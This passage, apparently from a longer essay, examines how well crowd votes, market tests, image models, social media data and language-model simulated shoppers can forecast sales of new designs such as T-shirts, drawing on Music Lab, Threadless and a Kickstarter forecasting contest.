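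Even a forecaster who knew every design's appeal exactly could not predict the part of sales due to luck. If log sales in two worlds have a correlation of c, this forecaster would explain a fraction c of the variation in log sales, and the forecast's correlation with them would be √c. If c is 0.5, for example, no vote, expert or computer program can be expected to achieve a correlation above 0.71. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) divides success into skill and luck in the same way, and shows that the share of variation due to skill is the highest R² any forecast can reach.

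The Music Lab papers don't report a correlation between single worlds, but it is possible to estimate one for the songs' rankings. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank across the eight worlds with visible counts, and found that the averages from the first two experiments had a correlation of 0.93. Averaging eight worlds cancels out much of the luck. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out the reliability of a single test from that of several combined, gives

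c = 0.93 / (8 − 7 × 0.93) = 0.62.

The best possible forecast of a song's rank in one world would then correlate at about 0.79 with the outcome. This estimate is rough because it treats the two experiments as equally noisy, when the second was probably noisier.

In the earlier calculation for Threadless, a perfect forecast picked designs that typically sold 5.4 times as much as the pool. With a ceiling of 0.79 on the correlation, the multiple falls to about 3.8. A vote with a correlation of 0.3 gives 1.7. If shirts are at all like songs, an ordinary vote is well below the ceiling, and a seller can gain a lot by improving the vote.

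Forecasting how well a hit will sell is harder than forecasting how products will rank. The most appealing songs had the least predictable shares of downloads, because a small difference in appeal near the top could grow into a large difference in downloads. This matters most to a seller deciding how many copies to print.

Salganik and Watts also tested how well the independent world would have worked as a market test. They measured error by adding up the gaps between each song's forecast share and its actual share in a world with visible counts. In the second experiment, forecasting equal shares for all 48 songs gave a total error of 0.77. Using the shares from the independent world as the forecast reduced the error by 16 percent, to 0.65. In the third experiment, it reduced the error by 38 percent.

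These percentages make market testing look weaker than it is. Shares in the independent world were much more equal than in the other worlds, so the forecast could not have predicted a very big hit. If the independent shares roughly followed a bell curve, their total distance from equal shares was about 0.27. Even if the songs had finished in exactly the forecast order, the error could have fallen by at most 0.27, or about 35 percent. A seller with past sales data can correct for this by widening the forecast gaps between designs. The Threadless elasticity of 1.28 for positive votes does so to some extent, because it is above 1.

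A song's success with one audience was almost useless for predicting its success with another. Using a song's share in a third-experiment world to predict its share in the second experiment reduced the error by only 2 percent, and doing the reverse increased it by 3 percent. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds with older visitors. On this evidence, a vote among the seller's own customers is a better forecast of sales than a bestseller list from another market.

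### Would shirts behave like songs?

Music Lab differs from a shop in ways that could raise or lower the limit on forecast accuracy. Salganik and colleagues expect copying to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it. But Music Lab's downloads were free, so visitors risked no money by following the crowd.

Revenue was about as unequal across Threadless designs as downloads were across songs in the first Music Lab experiment. If log revenue is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.65, its Gini coefficient is about 0.35, and the coefficients for the experiment's worlds ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. But limited batches held down sales of the bestselling shirts, and staff had already removed most of the weak designs. The similarity therefore doesn't show that Threadless customers copied each other as much as Music Lab visitors did.

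The closest test with pictures took place on a website where people voted for computer-generated images of hybrid animals. In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) assigned 549 visitors to 16 worlds. In half the worlds, vote counts were visible and images grew as they gained votes. In the other half, all the images were the same size. Visible votes raised the Gini coefficient by about 0.08, from a base of about 0.62, and widened the average gap between worlds from about 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points of the votes.

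This supports the Music Lab result, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers planned for at least 1,000 participants but stopped early because the site attracted too few. They also changed their measure of unpredictability after registering their plan. They collected 2,370 votes in all, only about 150 per world.

One criticism of the second Music Lab experiment is that popular songs had both a visible count and a better place on the page, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Epstein and colleagues cite later work by Abeliuk and others, who found that list order added more unpredictability than the counts did. They also cite a reanalysis by Krumme and others, who found that the counts affected which songs people chose to hear but not whether they then downloaded them. That would explain why another team found no effect of social influence in a laboratory experiment with only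 ten songs, since every participant could try them all.

Shoppers can take in a T-shirt at a glance, so copying each other probably matters less in a shop with 20 designs than in one with several hundred, where most shoppers never reach the later pages. The seller also controls the order in which designs appear. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), a mathematical analysis of markets like Music Lab, finds that the market becomes largely predictable if the page ranks products by quality instead of popularity. If a shop lists its bestsellers first, designs that sold well early by luck keep selling. Listing designs by votes would make sales follow the votes more closely, but it would also make the votes look more accurate than they are.

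The effect of false early popularity can also fade. In a follow-up that Epstein and colleagues describe, Salganik and Watts gave some songs false download counts. Some songs became popular because of those counts, but the best songs recovered in the long run. The false counts also reduced total downloads.

### Using the first sales

When people copy each other's choices, success is harder to forecast before release but easier to forecast soon after. Ormerod and Glass tried to identify the eventual winner from early Music Lab downloads. They waited until the average number of downloads per song was more than 10 percent above the median, a sign that a few songs were pulling ahead. In the eight worlds that listed popular songs first, this happened after about 40 to 60 of roughly 1,000 downloads. The song leading at that point won in four of the eight, and in two more the eventual winner was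 tied for the lead with two or three others. Ormerod and Glass could not identify a clear winner this way in any of the worlds with weaker influence or none.

The pair then tested the rule on held-out data from the two influenced worlds of the third experiment. It picked the winner in one and the runner-up in the other. This result is promising but rests on only two cases.

Martin and colleagues call forecasting from early sales "peeking" and separate it from forecasting in advance. Peeking works better, but it can help only with reprints, not with choosing which designs to make. A seller who prints a small batch of each chosen design and reorders quickly needs the vote only to choose the right designs, but one whose factory takes six months to fill an order needs a much better forecast.

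Martin and colleagues forecast how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using information about the users, the content and the past performance of identical links. Their best model explained less than half of the variation in spread. A new T-shirt has no identical predecessor, so a forecaster would have less information.

### Forecasts from social media and pictures

A seller can look for signs of demand in what people already post, search for and buy, instead of asking them to vote. According to INFORMS (2023), which published the study, researchers including Youran Fu and Marshall Fisher combined data from two clothing retailers and a footwear retailer with Twitter posts and Google search volumes to forecast demand for colours and fits months before the season.

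In a held-out test, adding the social media data reduced the average size of the forecast error by 24 to 57 percent compared with the retailers' existing methods. That is a big improvement for a retailer setting its first order.

However, the models forecast attributes, not individual designs. Thousands of people may post about olive green or wide trousers before a retailer orders either, but nobody can post about a fox drawing that only its designer has seen. A T-shirt seller could use social media data to decide which shirt colours to stock, and perhaps to learn that foxes are in fashion, but not to choose between two new fox drawings.

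Image models in effect estimate a new dress's sales from those of the past dresses most like it. They convert a product's picture into a long list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers, and learn from past products how those numbers relate to sales. According to the survey *New Fashion Products Performance Forecasting* (2025), such models can also use the product's category, release date and any planned discounts.

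Two recent systems forecast sales with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into a plausible sales curve. *Dif4FF* (2024) describes one, tested on VISUELLE, a standard collection of fashion products and their sales. Avogaro, Capogrosso and colleagues describe the other in *MDiFF* (2024). Both papers appeared in December 2024, and each team called its own system the most accurate available.

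*AI Tailoring* (2024) sets its model the easier task of sorting each product into a sales class, partly because earlier work had shown that exact figures are hard to forecast. Sorting designs into likely good and bad sellers may be enough for a seller who only wants a shorter list.

Any comparison of these systems with votes depends on the test data. A benchmark such as VISUELLE contains products that have already sold, and the researchers hide the sales from the model. This is a fair test if the test products came out later than the ones used for training, but the forecasts are still made after release. One task in *The multi-modal universe of fast-fashion*, which introduced the second version of VISUELLE, gives the model the first two weeks of sales, so it doesn't test forecasting before release.

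### Language models as survey respondents

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can also stand in for voters. The researcher tells it to answer as a particular kind of person, shows it a product and asks whether that person would buy it. Maier, Rismal and colleagues tried this in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), using 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal care products. Some of the researchers worked for Colgate-Palmolive.

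When the team asked for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always gave 3, although most real people had answered 4 or 5. So the team had the models reply in a sentence instead, and used a second program to measure how close that sentence was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. For example, if the closeness scores for points 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.32, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.40, subtracting the lowest score from each and dividing the results by their sum gives chances of 0, 7, 20, 40 and 33 percent, for an average rating of 4.0.

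To judge the result, the team split each survey's respondents into two random halves and measured how closely the halves agreed on which products were most appealing. The simulated consumers agreed with real people about 90 percent as closely, which is impressive for a method that needs no survey data from the seller.

The team adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these same 57 surveys, so this was not a held-out test. When the researchers left out the simulated consumers' age, income and other details, the spread of answers matched the real one better, but agreement about which products were appealing fell from 92 to 50 percent of the maximum. A seller who checks only whether simulated ratings have a realistic spread could therefore choose a model that barely distinguishes appealing products from unappealing ones.

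A model that matches survey answers may also predict sales poorly, because people's stated intentions are an imperfect guide to what they buy. Suppose the simulated ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with real people's purchase intent, and purchase intent has a correlation of 0.4 with log sales. The simulated ratings' correlation with sales could then be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.76. It would be near the bottom if the model missed the part of people's answers that predicts purchases, and near the top if it filtered out their polite exaggeration. Only sales data can show where in this range the correlation falls, and Maier and colleagues had none.

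Comparisons with real behaviour are rarer. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises one in which researchers checked GPT-4's similarity ratings for car brands against surveys and records of which cars people traded in for which. Agreement on the similarity ratings was over 75 percent, but people had been writing about these brands for decades.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) separates two ways in which a simulated panel can mislead a seller. It may represent the wrong mix of customers, or it may give the wrong answers for the right ones. Suppose 30 percent of a shop's customers are young, and 20 percent of young customers and 10 percent of older ones would buy a shirt, so 13 percent would buy it overall. A simulated panel that is 60 percent young, and in which 30 percent of the young people and 10 percent of the older ones say yes, gives 22 percent. Reweighting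 the panel to match the shop's customers lowers the figure to 16 percent, but only answers from real people can correct the remaining error.

In one earlier test, a simulated panel matched Americans' political choices closely overall, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, but the correlation for political independents was only about 0.02. In another study, simulated shoppers were willing to pay about three times as much as real people for a projector built into a laptop, although a later model came close to the human figure.

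Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models imitating particular survey respondents came close to people's average judgment of whether fees were fair, but their answers varied less. This could matter a lot in a design vote because, at Threadless, neutral votes went with lower revenue and positive votes with higher revenue. A simulated panel that gave nearly every design a 2 or 3 would not show which designs people are enthusiastic about.

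Language models can judge creative work, but their preferences can differ from those of experts. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) instead relied on 678 marketing professionals, who compared 11,012 pairs of marketing insights or campaign ideas written by language models. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026), which includes a study of 15 Kickstarter products, suggests that brand prestige or fashionability may change people's creativity ratings without changing the models' ratings in the same way. If so, a model might judge a plain drawing well but misjudge a shirt that sells because of who made it.

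### A crowd and language models on the same projects

Nobody seems to have published a test that compares a public vote with a model's forecasts for the same unreleased designs and then checks both against sales. The closest study is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a contest to forecast crowdfunding for 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, so that data couldn't have included the results.

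Over three days in the autumn of 2025, people and models read the same anonymous 500-word summaries and predicted which projects would raise the most. The summaries left out how much each project had raised so far. The models and 346 managers judged pairs of projects, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects. The researchers posted the forecasts to a public archive before the campaigns ended.

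| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 is not clearly better than guessing. The managers' combined ranking fell below that, so it had no proven value. The best model's lead over the managers was too large to attribute to chance, but its lead over the best investor was less certain.

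The 0.74 is probably a little high, because it is the score of Gemini, the best of the 19 models the researchers tested. Most of the GPT-5 family scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's score wasn't a fluke, but a seller could not easily have known which models to trust. The two Claude models did well on general tests but finished near the bottom of the 19. Averaging several forecasters did not beat the best model, and neither did teams of people and models.

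Unlike voters in a design vote, the managers judged technology projects from text alone and predicted what other people would fund instead of saying what they liked. Each made only three comparisons, so each project appeared in about 70 judgments, compared with about 900 votes for an average Threadless design. The result shows that a crowd can forecast less accurately than a model, but it doesn't show that 900 people choosing shirts for themselves would.

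Several models scored above 0.6 at predicting the final ranking of Kickstarter projects, even though the site shows visitors how much a project has raised, so backers can copy each other. These projects were easier to rank than 30 similar T-shirts because some had raised hundreds of times more than others.

The table below shows how far each test was from forecasting sales of an unreleased product.

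| Forecast | What the researchers checked it against | Did they make it before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and searches (INFORMS) | Retailers' demand for colours and fits | No, they used held-out records |
| Product images (*Dif4FF*) | Past sales in a benchmark | No, they hid known sales from the model |
| Simulated shoppers (Maier and colleagues) | Real people's purchase intent | No, the surveys already existed |
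| Language models (Csaszar and colleagues) | Money raised on Kickstarter | Yes, while the campaigns were running |

### Are new designs missing from the data?

Murali Mantrala, whose research found that customers forecast fashion sales better than professional buyers, doubts that models can replace a crowd. He told the University of Kansas that fashion items are new, "so they are not in the data", while a crowd may know something intuitively. He and his co-author did not test this claim, because they compared customers with buyers, not with a model.

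A forecaster doesn't need the sales record of a particular shirt if it resembles others that have one. None of the 30 Kickstarter projects was in the models' training data, and several models still did well at ranking them. Voters also judge a new design by comparing it with things they have seen before.

There is better support for a weaker version of the argument, that forecasts get worse as a product moves further from anything in the data. Avogaro and colleagues say that existing image models often perform poorly on items unlike their training data, and designed their system to reduce the problem. Maier and colleagues think their method worked because people have written a great deal online about products such as toothpaste, and warn that it would fail where there is little to learn from. In one test that Tigre and Souto review, simulated answers were within about 4 percentage points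 of the real result on a question that pollsters often ask, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about the same kind of political issue.

A T-shirt seller should expect a model to do best on familiar designs, such as another cat or mountain sunset, and worst on the unusual ones that might start a trend. A model could safely shorten a long list by removing near-copies of designs that have sold badly. Using it to remove unusual designs before people vote would be riskier, because those are the designs on which votes are most likely to add information the model lacks.

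A seller that already runs votes can cheaply test whether the votes or a model's scores better predict sales. It can have the model score every design on the day voting closes, store the scores with the votes, and compare both with sales a year later. If one forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with sales, the other has 0.3, and the two have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, the seller needs about 180 released designs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Threadless printed that many in about eight months.
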